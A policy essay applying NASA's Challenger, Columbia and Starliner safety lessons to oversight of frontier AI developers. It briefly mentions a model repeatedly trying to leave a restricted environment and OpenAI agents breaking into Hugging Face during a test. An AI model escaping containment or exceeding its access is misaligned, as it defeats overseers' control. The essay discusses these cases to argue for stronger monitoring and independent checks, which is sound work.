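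Vaughan's account better explains why NASA was still flying with this joint in January 1986. It works less well for the last three hours, when engineers recommended against launching and four managers reversed that recommendation.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted Vaughan's explanation and found the same pattern in NASA's handling of falling foam. This endorsement was not fully independent, because Vaughan worked for the board and largely wrote the relevant chapter. The board also acknowledged that Thiokol's engineers wrote a series of worried memos before Challenger, whereas investigators found no similar series about the foam.

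### 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 flights, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. If the engineers were right, the chance of at least one loss by then was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. If the managers were right, it was about 1 in 4,000. Over the shuttle's whole history, about 1 flight in 68 ended in a loss.

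Managers could have seen the risk in launch records. A NASA range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate for a mature design a little below 1 in 100. NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

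Feynman found a similar spread of opinion about the shuttle's main engines. NASA's managers put the chance of a failure at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. On this question, the government's own engineers were much more pessimistic than the contractor's, but their estimate had not changed the managers' minds.

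Feynman was especially scornful of NASA's claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the point of failure. Engineers who give a bridge a safety factor of three build it to hold three times its expected load, in case of surprises. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor.

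Feynman compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the player will survive the next. The Columbia board rejected the comparison because a player knows they could die, while NASA's managers believed each launch was safe. The board was right about the managers' belief, but Feynman's point was that their record of successful flights did not justify it.

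### What a readiness review needs

NASA rewrote its procedures after the Challenger accident. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, published in 1987, only the head of the shuttle program could waive a launch constraint. Each contractor had to sign a certificate of readiness two weeks before launch and reaffirm it the day before. NASA recorded the main meetings and published minutes, and the crew's commander or a representative attended the readiness review. It also created a headquarters safety office, whose staff took part in these meetings.

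These changes would probably have exposed the O-ring constraint to more people, but they might not have changed the outcome of the phone call, because Thiokol did sign a recommendation to launch. In 2003, managers still asked engineers for proof of danger before they would request pictures of Columbia's wing. A review that could have stopped the Challenger launch would have needed several other things.

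The people who want to proceed should have to show that they have tested the conditions. The limits need to be in writing well before the decision, which would have answered Mulloy's fair complaint about a new rule the night before launch. Thiokol's coldest full motor test had been at about 40°F. Under a written limit based on that test, a forecast in the 20s would have meant no launch unless the most senior official signed a waiver, and nobody would have had to prove that a seal would fail.

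The review should also record what each engineer thinks. Reinartz asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed and took silence for agreement. Boisjoly said nobody had polled him, and he believed the managers were entitled to decide. If the chairman had asked each engineer for a signed yes or no, the final form would have shown Boisjoly and Thompson against the launch. Rockwell would also have had to give a clear answer about the ice instead of vague advice. Any objection should then stay attached to the certificate in the objector's own words, because each manager on the way up is tempted to shorten it. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings had been cut to a single chart, with nothing about temperature, by the time it reached headquarters.

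Finally, an engineer who has lost the argument inside the company needs a way to reach the official who makes the decision. McDonald was at the launch site and in the same room as NASA managers, but those managers had pressed for the launch, so he needed Aldrich's telephone number and the right to call him.

Engineers who object should always get a hearing, but not a veto. NASA launched many shuttles that somebody was worried about, and a program that stopped for every doubt would never fly. The decision-maker can ask what would resolve the doubt and what the consequences of waiting would be. For Challenger, waiting for a warmer day would have meant a delay and some embarrassment.

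A frontier AI developer could similarly write down the conditions it has tested, such as how long a model can work without a person checking it, how many copies run together, and which tools they can use. Employees who wanted to go beyond those limits would have to provide new evidence. Reviewers should also be careful with the kind of safety factor that Feynman criticized. If a monitor catches a model on its third attempt to leave a restricted environment, the two attempts it missed are evidence against the design.

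### Objections inside AI companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, reports a disagreement that resembles Thiokol's. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described it. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

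The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them test models for a living or what evidence they have. Their fears do not prove that the models are dangerous, but Boisjoly could not prove his case either. A government official who read the Axios story would have the same trouble judging it that Aldrich would have had if he had heard only that "some people at Thiokol" were concerned.

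Other employees have objected openly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter addresses industry-wide policy, so it doesn't identify a particular release for officials to review. Its signatories may also disagree about how dangerous today's models are.

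A government could learn more by repeating Feynman's exercise. It could ask a company's evaluators, security staff and executives separately how likely a given model is to cause a specified kind of harm in its first year of use. The estimates would be rough, and staff might exaggerate or play down the danger. But if the estimates differed a thousandfold, as they did at NASA, officials would still know where to investigate.

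Employees will not answer candidly if doing so could cost them their savings. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, putting nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared came from legal conduct.

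Sayidali and colleagues also describe a more recent dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such uncertainty discourages other employees from speaking up, but they are campaigning for stronger laws and picked a case that suits their argument.

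McDonald's experience after Challenger shows why engineers who speak up need protection. According to the Online Ethics Center, he alerted the Rogers Commission to the telephone conference. Thiokol then took away much of his responsibility. It gave him a senior role in redesigning the joint only after members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts. Boisjoly, who had also testified, was shunned at work and left the company.

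### What the law protects

The protection an AI employee has depends on where the employee works, what the job is, and whether the company has broken a law.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act |
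| New York's general labor law | Current and former employees | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, usually after the employee has tried to tell the employer |
| US federal contractor law | Employees of companies with federal contracts | Breaches of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, and officials who oversee the contract, among others |
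| European Union, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | National authorities or the EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public |

California's law also requires large developers to set up a channel for anonymous internal reports and to give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on their response. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed whom the law covers. A safety evaluator probably qualifies, but a programmer who notices that a colleague has switched off a monitor may not, at least under this law.

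California also sets a high threshold for harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who feared for the lives of seven people, as Boisjoly did, would have to show that the company had broken the law in some other way.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. New York's general labor law is broader than California's AI law in one respect, because it protects any employee who reasonably believes the public is in substantial danger, even if nothing illegal has happened.

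No federal whistleblower law is written specifically for AI employees. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect people who report AI dangers as well as crimes, and Congress was still considering similar proposals in August 2026. Meanwhile, the Obernolte and Trahan draft would temporarily block state laws on frontier AI safety. If its final wording covered California's whistleblower rules, employees could lose those protections without gaining a federal replacement.

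Whistleblower protection is one more reason for a government to use contracts. The law for federal contractors protects engineers at NASA's suppliers today, and its wording is broad enough to cover someone in Boisjoly's position. It would seem to cover employees of an AI developer with a federal contract too, but it is less clear whether it protects an employee who reports on a model that the company built for the public and never sold to the government. A contract could explicitly protect reports about any model the company trains and cancel secrecy agreements that stop staff from talking to the contracting agency.

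European law is more generous to employees when the reason for a dismissal is disputed. An employee needs to show only that they made a protected report and then suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it acted for another reason. In California, the employee first has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. But the EU's rules protect reports about breaches of EU law, and a researcher in San Francisco would have trouble enforcing them against an American employer.

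A report also has to reach someone who can act before the launch. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the state's law but does not approve models, and CAISI has no power to delay a release. The closest equivalent to Aldrich's power to hold a launch is the EU AI Office's power to order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. That power would be much less useful to an employee worried about a model the company was using only in its own offices in California.

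## Giving an independent body the power to stop work

Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the conference call on the night before Challenger launched, and they could not have stopped the launch even if they had been there. NASA had created safety offices after the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. It reorganized them after Challenger and again after Columbia, but it has never given an independent safety official the final decision on whether to fly.

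### Safety offices that depended on the programs they checked

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after the same fire, can advise the administrator and Congress, but it cannot order a change or hold a launch. Up to four of its nine members could be NASA employees, although few were in later years, and NASA supplied most of its support staff.

All nine members of NASA's safety panel resigned in September 2003 after criticism from Congress and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, according to Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns*. NASA appointed new members, and the panel can still only advise. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel repeated concerns about how NASA decides whether to build a system or buy it, four years after first recommending clearer criteria.

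The safety offices that NASA opened at its headquarters and human spaceflight centers had a different weakness, because the programs they checked controlled much of their funding. The Rogers Commission tried to fix this in 1986 by recommending a headquarters office with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency and enough staff of its own. NASA created the office that July. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found, however, that the office's head could set policy and give advice but could not direct the safety staff at the centers, who still relied on other parts of NASA for money.

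In 1990 GAO concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It was more concerned about NASA's centers than its headquarters, because the centers' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Most of NASA's safety managers told GAO that central funding would make them independent. NASA had still not introduced central funding when the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003.

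By then, shuttle managers were in effect buying safety services from the centers, so a smaller budget meant less safety work. The shuttle program manager had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief had four safety roles, covering the center, the shuttle program and headquarters. He ran each prelaunch safety review for headquarters and also advised the program manager on safety, so he was reviewing his own work.

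NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop work at the first sign of a problem. In practice, according to the board, safety staff had to choose between approving the shuttle program's analysis and arguing against people who nearly always had more information. The program had also granted itself waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards it tracked that could destroy a shuttle and its crew. More than 36% of those waivers, or at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years.

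### Three keys to a launch

In 2002, a 14-member task force, supported by RAND, studied how NASA could bring more competition into shuttle operations. It found that no independent body could halt a critical part of a mission, and proposed that a launch should need "three keys", held by NASA, the contractor that operated the shuttle, and a new safety organization. Any of them could stop a launch by refusing to certify that the shuttle was ready.

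The third key was a sensible response to what went wrong with Challenger, when NASA and Thiokol were each reassured by the other's approval. Someone who was neither the customer nor the supplier would have had less reason to give way. But a safety official who appears only at the final review must judge other people's evidence quickly, when everyone else is ready to proceed.

The Columbia board called the idea imperfect and recommended giving independent engineers power much earlier. It wanted a technical authority, a group of engineers outside the program's chain of command who would be responsible for its technical requirements and would be the only people able to waive them. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained, in a remark Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The engineers would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze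 hazards across the whole shuttle, and verify that it was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

This might have changed what happened before Columbia's last flight, because the technical authority, not shuttle managers, would have decided whether the October 2002 foam loss was an in-flight anomaly. A program that has to ask outsiders for a waiver must also write down its reasons. In a transcript published by the Department of Energy, a board member argued that managers might have realized how serious the problem was if they had analyzed the foam losses in more detail.

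One reasonable objection to adding more checkers is that each new layer of protection adds complexity. The board warned NASA about this after studying "normal accident" theory, which holds that complicated systems fail in ways nobody expects. People may also check their own work less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. The board's answer was to give the technical authority ownership of the requirements, making it responsible for the engineering as well as for criticizing it.

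### The Navy and the Aerospace Corporation

The board based its recommendation partly on three organizations that had managed dangerous technology well. They have quite different powers.

| | What it controls | Who can stop the work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Every stage of the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from research and design to crew training and disposal | Naval Reactors, which sets the limits within which the fleet must operate | More than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident by 2003 |
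| SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program | The requirements that keep submarines from flooding and help them surface if they do | The engineers who own the requirements, and a separate group that checks compliance | One submarine lost since the program began in 1963, compared with 16 lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963 |
| The Aerospace Corporation | An independent check of each Air Force rocket, from its design requirements to a review after the flight | The Air Force, after receiving Aerospace's letter on whether the rocket is ready | 2.9% of launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones |

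Naval Reactors has the most power because it is responsible for the reactors as well as their safety. It expects contractors to recommend what they think is technically right without guessing what headquarters wants, the opposite of what Thiokol's managers did. When nobody disagrees with a proposal, the office's leaders are supposed to look for weaknesses themselves. But its methods would be hard to copy in a commercial industry, because the Navy owns its ships and no competitor is trying to get a reactor to market first.

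SUBSAFE is a better model for overseeing AI developers because it separates the people who manage a submarine project from the people who can change its safety requirements. The Navy started the program two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It restricted how deep a boat could dive and how it could maneuver until the boat passed the new certification, instead of keeping every submarine in port. The Navy has lost one submarine since, the Scorpion, which had not been fully certified.

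The Aerospace Corporation can withhold its letter, but the Air Force decides whether to launch. The letter influences that decision because the Air Force pays for the launch, owns the satellite and would have to explain why it had ignored a warning.

### NASA's technical authority since 2003

NASA's first response was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), which brings in specialists to do independent tests and analysis on difficult problems. NASA (2004) described it as drawing on technical talent from across the country. The center was still assessing high-risk projects in fiscal 2025, according to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*. It gives NASA a second opinion the agency often lacked on the shuttle, but program managers do not need its approval.

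At a hearing in September 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that NASA was promoting safety reforms that did not seem to address the problems the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had found (House Committee on Science, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2004).

NASA then created something close to what the board had recommended. The chief engineer chose expert "warrant holders", each responsible for one system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for one field of engineering. They approved any waivers in their area, and their funding came from a headquarters pool instead of the programs. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as a program manager, and headquarters settled disagreements between them.

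The system lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, moved the authority into the engineering departments at NASA's centers and gave each project a chief engineer. These engineers report through their center's director, not to the program manager. Before a flight, the engineers certify that the requirements are good enough, the program manager certifies that the spacecraft meets them, and the safety office certifies that the program manager is right. This resembles the three-key proposal, except that all the keyholders are within NASA and the administrator can overrule any of them.

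Griffin had a good argument for the change. Warrant holders were spread across the agency in a "virtual organization", while the engineers doing the work reported to other people, so responsibility was unclear. But the new arrangement put technical authority under center directors, whose centers depend for much of their work on the programs being overseen.

In June 2006, Griffin overruled Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, who had voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off another part of the tank. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, which does not prove that Griffin was right. But the dissent had at least reached the person making the decision, unlike Thiokol's objections in 1986.

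### Whether it worked on Starliner

NASA's technical authorities had been in place for almost 20 years when it launched two astronauts on Starliner in 2024. The authorities did not stop NASA from accepting a known risk of thruster failures, and the agency's wish for a second crew provider at times overrode technical concerns, according to Aerospace America.

The program was also under constant schedule pressure. In the five years before the flight, it spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. The Space Review reported that many witnesses believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew.

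The arguments continued while the capsule was docked at the station. Some employees felt they had to prove Starliner was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had felt about Challenger. One compared opposing the program's optimists to "pushing a rock uphill". Staff outside Boeing and NASA's commercial crew program felt particularly excluded, according to Scientific American.

Confusion over who was in charge made this worse. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the advisory panel, said NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. The declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. According to NASA, the panel now wants the agency to make such declarations promptly.

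In August 2024, about 11 weeks after the docking, NASA's leaders rejected Boeing's view that the capsule was safe enough and decided to bring it back without its crew. That was an improvement on Columbia, when managers shut down the discussion within days. But the safety system worked only after the thrusters had failed with people on board.

The panel puts part of the blame on the contract, whose terms it found had influenced how many engineers NASA assigned, how it checked Boeing's work, and who was accountable. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low earth orbit* reports the panel's warning that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. Even without formally abolishing its technical authority, NASA could lose the four things the panel says such an authority needs: independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards for every program,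 enough resources, and lasting support from the agency's leaders.

### Which AI checkers could say no

CAISI's voluntary agreements do not let it stop a release. Several proposals would make outside checks compulsory, but they differ on what should happen when a checker finds a serious problem.

| Proposal | Who checks | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, June 2026 | CAISI, plus private assessors that it certifies | Nothing, though federal agencies would refuse to use untested models |
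| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Independent evaluators, with a government agency reviewing their work | New releases and, in extreme cases, use of models already released |
| Dario Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies | Training that the government considers too risky |
| Licensed private verifiers | Private organizations that the government approves | Whatever the law makes conditional on their approval |

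OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The developer would then have to publish the findings and its response, but would decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that CAISI is a new institution that needs to build its expertise first, and that a strong system should have several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper.

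Publishing the findings would put some pressure on a company, much as an unfavorable letter from the Aerospace Corporation would on the Air Force. But the Air Force wants to know whether its own satellite is about to blow up. An AI developer would be reading criticism of a product it was eager to sell, and most of the people the product might harm would not be its customers.

The deadline is also a problem, because OpenAI's plan would treat an evaluation unfinished by then as permission, whereas NASA does not launch if a signature is missing from the certificate of readiness. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, including agreed ways to measure several of the risks. The requirement would therefore have force only if CAISI had the staff to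 keep up with every frontier release. The institute is especially concerned that Congress could block state AI laws immediately and then take years to build the federal system meant to replace them.

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would let a government agency act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
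- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the model's safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing more models until the company fixed the problem, or limits on a model that people were already using. Anthropic offers these powers as options and says a government could start with something lighter. To prevent abuse, it suggests that the agency could be required to ask a court to impose penalties, except for temporary orders in an emergency, and could be barred from acting on its own opinion of a model's risk. In that case, the power to stop a model would in practice depend on the evaluator, because the agency could not stop a complete, properly evaluated model that neither the evaluator nor the company considered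 dangerous.

The Institute for Security and Technology compares Anthropic's plan to the way the FAA certifies aircraft. Aviation is very safe, but Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a legal power to block is not enough. The FAA approved the plane in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had not fully explained how a new flight control system worked, and the system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying after the first crash.

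Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He wants the government to be able to block risky training, and he wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The power over training fills an important gap, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, when a checker who could only block releases would have had nothing to block.

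In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments set the results they want, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy their services. Competition would encourage the regulators to find better methods, and they could pay staff more than the government does. A regulator could stop a model only if the law required its approval before training or release.

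A company would have an incentive to choose the most lenient verifier. Anthropic recommends that the government rate evaluators, sometimes assign them at random, pay them from a common fund, and make them wait before taking jobs with the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But they would need better pay and faster hiring than CAISI offers now.

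### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that smaller rivals cannot, and a license can keep newcomers out. The companies also know more about the technology than officials do, so they can steer the rules toward tests they already pass.

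Anthropic replies that its rules would apply only to very large developers, not start-ups. A company would have to train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, a measure of computing power, and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue.

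Delay would hurt a challenger more than the audit itself would. A company with one good model and impatient investors might not survive a 90-day wait that Google would barely notice. But the wait before using a much stronger model would apply first to the leading company and give its rivals time to catch up. Sacks's charge is therefore weaker against that rule than against a license that every new developer needed.

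It is stronger against some parts of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI wants federal law to override state rules on frontier safety, and wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the companies it would measure. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal system at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. But a company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good, and the government could adopt the power to block and still write the tests itself.

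Officials could also misuse that power. The Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 without publishing a standard that the company had failed to meet. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat models with the same capabilities alike and let a developer challenge a decision quickly in court.

### What the checker would need

NASA's safety offices were weakest when the programs they checked paid for them. A body that checks AI developers could instead be funded by a fee that Congress sets and every large developer pays into a common fund. If it had 100 technical staff at $400,000 each, they would cost $40 million a year, or $8 million for each of five developers. Anthropic takes in about that much every hour. Computing would cost extra. Like the proposed national laboratory, the body should leave the job of promoting American AI to another organization.

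The independent body should also set the risk thresholds, classify incidents, and be the only one able to grant waivers. OpenAI currently writes its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them, as the shuttle program decided which foam losses counted as anomalies. Each waiver should expire after a fixed period, or when the company releases a stronger model, so that waivers don't accumulate and go unreviewed until an accident.

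Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam that struck Columbia, but they had no independent analysis to offer. A body overseeing an AI developer would need a right to see the developer's records, including those for models that only employees use, and enough computing power to repeat important tests itself.

The power to stop work should come in degrees. A checker that can only forbid a release will hesitate to act on a problem that might be minor. The Navy's limits on uncertified submarines suggest a better approach. The checker could bar a model from the internet, reduce the number of copies running together, or restrict it to a few users. These limits would stay in place until the developer provided better evidence, even if a deadline passed.

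A checker with no responsibility for cost or schedule may be too cautious, so a senior official outside the company should be able to overrule it. The official would have to give the reasons in writing and send them to Congress with the checker's objection attached.

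## Investigating accidents and making the company pay

When a project goes wrong despite its inspectors and reviews, the government has to find out why, decide what the company should lose, and make sure anyone hurt gets compensation. NASA first decides how serious the accident was, because that largely determines who investigates it.

### NASA's mishap classes

NASA calls accidents "mishaps" and sorts them by cost and injury. The thresholds below come from a NASA table and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

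| Class | Damage and direct cost | Injury or illness |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | $2 million or more, the loss of a crewed craft, or (with exceptions) an unexpected loss of control in flight | A death, a permanent total disability, or three or more people in the hospital |
| Type B | $500,000 to $2 million | A permanent partial disability |
| Type C | $50,000 to $500,000 | Time off work, restricted duties, or one or two people in the hospital |
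| Type D | $20,000 to $50,000 | An injury that needs more than first aid |
| Close call | Less than $20,000 | None, or one that needs only first aid |

The head of the headquarters directorate that runs the program usually appoints the investigators for a Type A mishap, though the administrator can step in. Center directors usually handle smaller mishaps. The person who chooses the investigators of a serious accident may therefore have approved the program's budget and schedule.

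NASA's contracts also require suppliers to report mishaps. In 2006 NASA logged 715 mishaps and 920 close calls. Close calls ought to be far more common than mishaps, so staff probably reported only some of them.

### Two boards that could question NASA

President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission six days after the Challenger accident, taking the inquiry out of NASA's hands. In mid-February, after learning of the telephone conference with Thiokol, the commission asked NASA to keep anyone involved in the launch decision off the teams analyzing the accident. Otherwise, some managers might have helped investigate their own decisions.

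The Columbia board started out much closer to NASA. After Challenger, the agency had made plans for such a board, and it set this one up within two hours of losing contact with the shuttle. Members of Congress complained that the board was not independent enough, and NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, loosened its terms. Its chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, hired his own staff. The board decided at the outset to examine NASA's history, budget and management as well as the damaged wing.

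The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that its 13 members had more than 120 staff and the help of about 400 NASA engineers. In nearly seven months, they examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. The board worked mostly in public, but it let employees speak off the record about safety so they could criticize their managers frankly.

Relying on 400 NASA engineers was somewhat risky, because many people at NASA doubted that foam could break a wing panel. In July 2003, the board had testers fire a piece of foam at a real panel, and it knocked out a hole about 16 inches across.

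In 2005 Congress required the president to appoint an independent commission within seven days if NASA loses a crew, or a crewed spacecraft that it owns or uses under contract. The law would have applied to Starliner if the capsule had been lost. Because it survived, NASA had to decide for itself how serious the problems on the flight had been.

### Twenty-one months to classify Starliner

Starliner's crewed test met the Type A definition in two ways, and NASA cited both when it classified the flight in February 2026. The capsule had lost maneuverability as it approached the space station, and the financial damage was about $200 million, or 100 times the $2 million threshold, according to Administrator Jared Isaacman. NASA knew about the loss of control from the first day. By September 2024, when the capsule returned without its crew, NASA must also have known that the cost would pass $2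 million.

According to NASA OIG, the agency took 21 months to classify the flight because its rules were ambiguous, and the resulting delays persist. The flight may have been hard to classify partly because the crew regained control, reached the station and came home unhurt, which does not look like a mission failure in the ordinary sense.

The delay mattered because the commercial crew program spent the first eight months investigating itself. By the time the independent team took over, Boeing and the program had already been working on explanations and repairs. The agency also had four leaders between the flight and the classification, which probably made matters worse.

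The independent team examined NASA as well as Boeing. Isaacman said the "most troubling" failures were in NASA's decisions and leadership, and he promised changes among its managers.

In the meantime, a small NASA team had spent 2024 revising the rules and gathering comments from the people who use them, according to NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025). In June 2026 the inspector general still recommended clearer mishap classes, and NASA agreed. A simpler solution would be to start an independent inquiry whenever a crewed vehicle loses control and settle the class later.

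### What accidents cost the contractors

NASA's contractors have usually lost much less money than their accidents cost.

| Accident | Company | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Morton Thiokol | $10 million of its fee, and any profit on redesigning the booster joint |
| NOAA-N Prime weather satellite, 2003 | Lockheed Martin | Its profit on the satellite, for which it recorded a $30 million charge |
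| Columbia, 2003 | United Space Alliance | About $45 million in fees |
| Starliner, 2024 | Boeing | More than $2 billion in extra costs over the whole program |

Thiokol avoided accepting legal responsibility for the Challenger accident by giving up $10 million, about 0.6% of the $1.7 billion that NASA spent on the replacement shuttle, Endeavour.

The satellite fell off a cart in Lockheed Martin's factory because workers had not checked that it was bolted down. NASA put the damage at $223 million. The company was at fault, but the government paid most of the repair bill.

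Boeing's loss is by far the largest, nearly half the original value of its $4.2 billion contract, but it came from the ordinary terms of a fixed-price contract. Boeing had to pay for every extra test or redesign, but flying with doubtful thrusters cost it nothing until they failed. Under such terms, a company is more likely to lose money for being late than for taking a risk.

NASA also weakened its hold over Boeing by authorizing flights that the company might never make. In 2026, the inspector general questioned $127.9 million in payments for those flights. The office's figures for earlier payments are inconsistent. Its 2026 audit summary lists $43 million questioned in 2019, while its later overview lists $187 million. According to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, NASA agreed to delay payments until it certifies the capsule.

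### Did penalties make the work safer?

The House committee that investigated Challenger found that NASA's contract incentives mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule targets and did little to promote safety. The safety gates in the 1996 shuttle contract were meant to improve on this. NASA officials also periodically judged the company's work, including its safety record, to set an award fee.

But United Space Alliance also kept its 35% share of any savings, which showed up quickly in the accounts. The harm from a missing inspection might not show up for years. Suppose the company expected to lose $45 million in fees if it lost a shuttle. About one flight in 68 ended in a loss over the program's history, so at six flights a year the expected penalty was:

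$45 million × 6 ÷ 68 ≈ $4 million a year

If the company cut $10 million a year from inspections, it would keep $3.5 million of the savings. The cuts would have to raise the chance of a disaster by almost 90%, from 1 in 68 to about 1 in 36, before the expected penalty canceled out the gain. Probably nobody at the company did this calculation, and the company could have lost the whole contract after another disaster. Still, the calculation shows how little a fixed penalty for a rare event does to offset small, steady savings.

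Thiokol's redesigned boosters flew on 110 more missions without causing another loss. Little of that success can be attributed to the fee, because NASA supervised the redesign closely and a panel of outside engineers reviewed it.

Penalties could encourage silence, because an award fee depends on the problems NASA records, and a contractor gains when they go unrecorded. The Columbia board blamed managers' instructions, not the fee, for how few rejections Kennedy's inspectors recorded, but the fee gave the contractor no reason to object.

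NASA also runs the best-known alternative, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected about two million confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics since 1976. The FAA pays for the system but has NASA run it because NASA cannot punish anyone in aviation. The FAA waives its penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents. The system gathers many more warnings than fines could, but it relies on voluntary reports and cannot show how common a problem is.

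### Paying the people who were hurt

In 1986 the government and Thiokol settled with the families of four Challenger astronauts for $7.7 million, of which Thiokol paid 60%. No one on the ground was hurt when Columbia's wreckage fell over Texas and Louisiana, although two searchers later died when their helicopter crashed.

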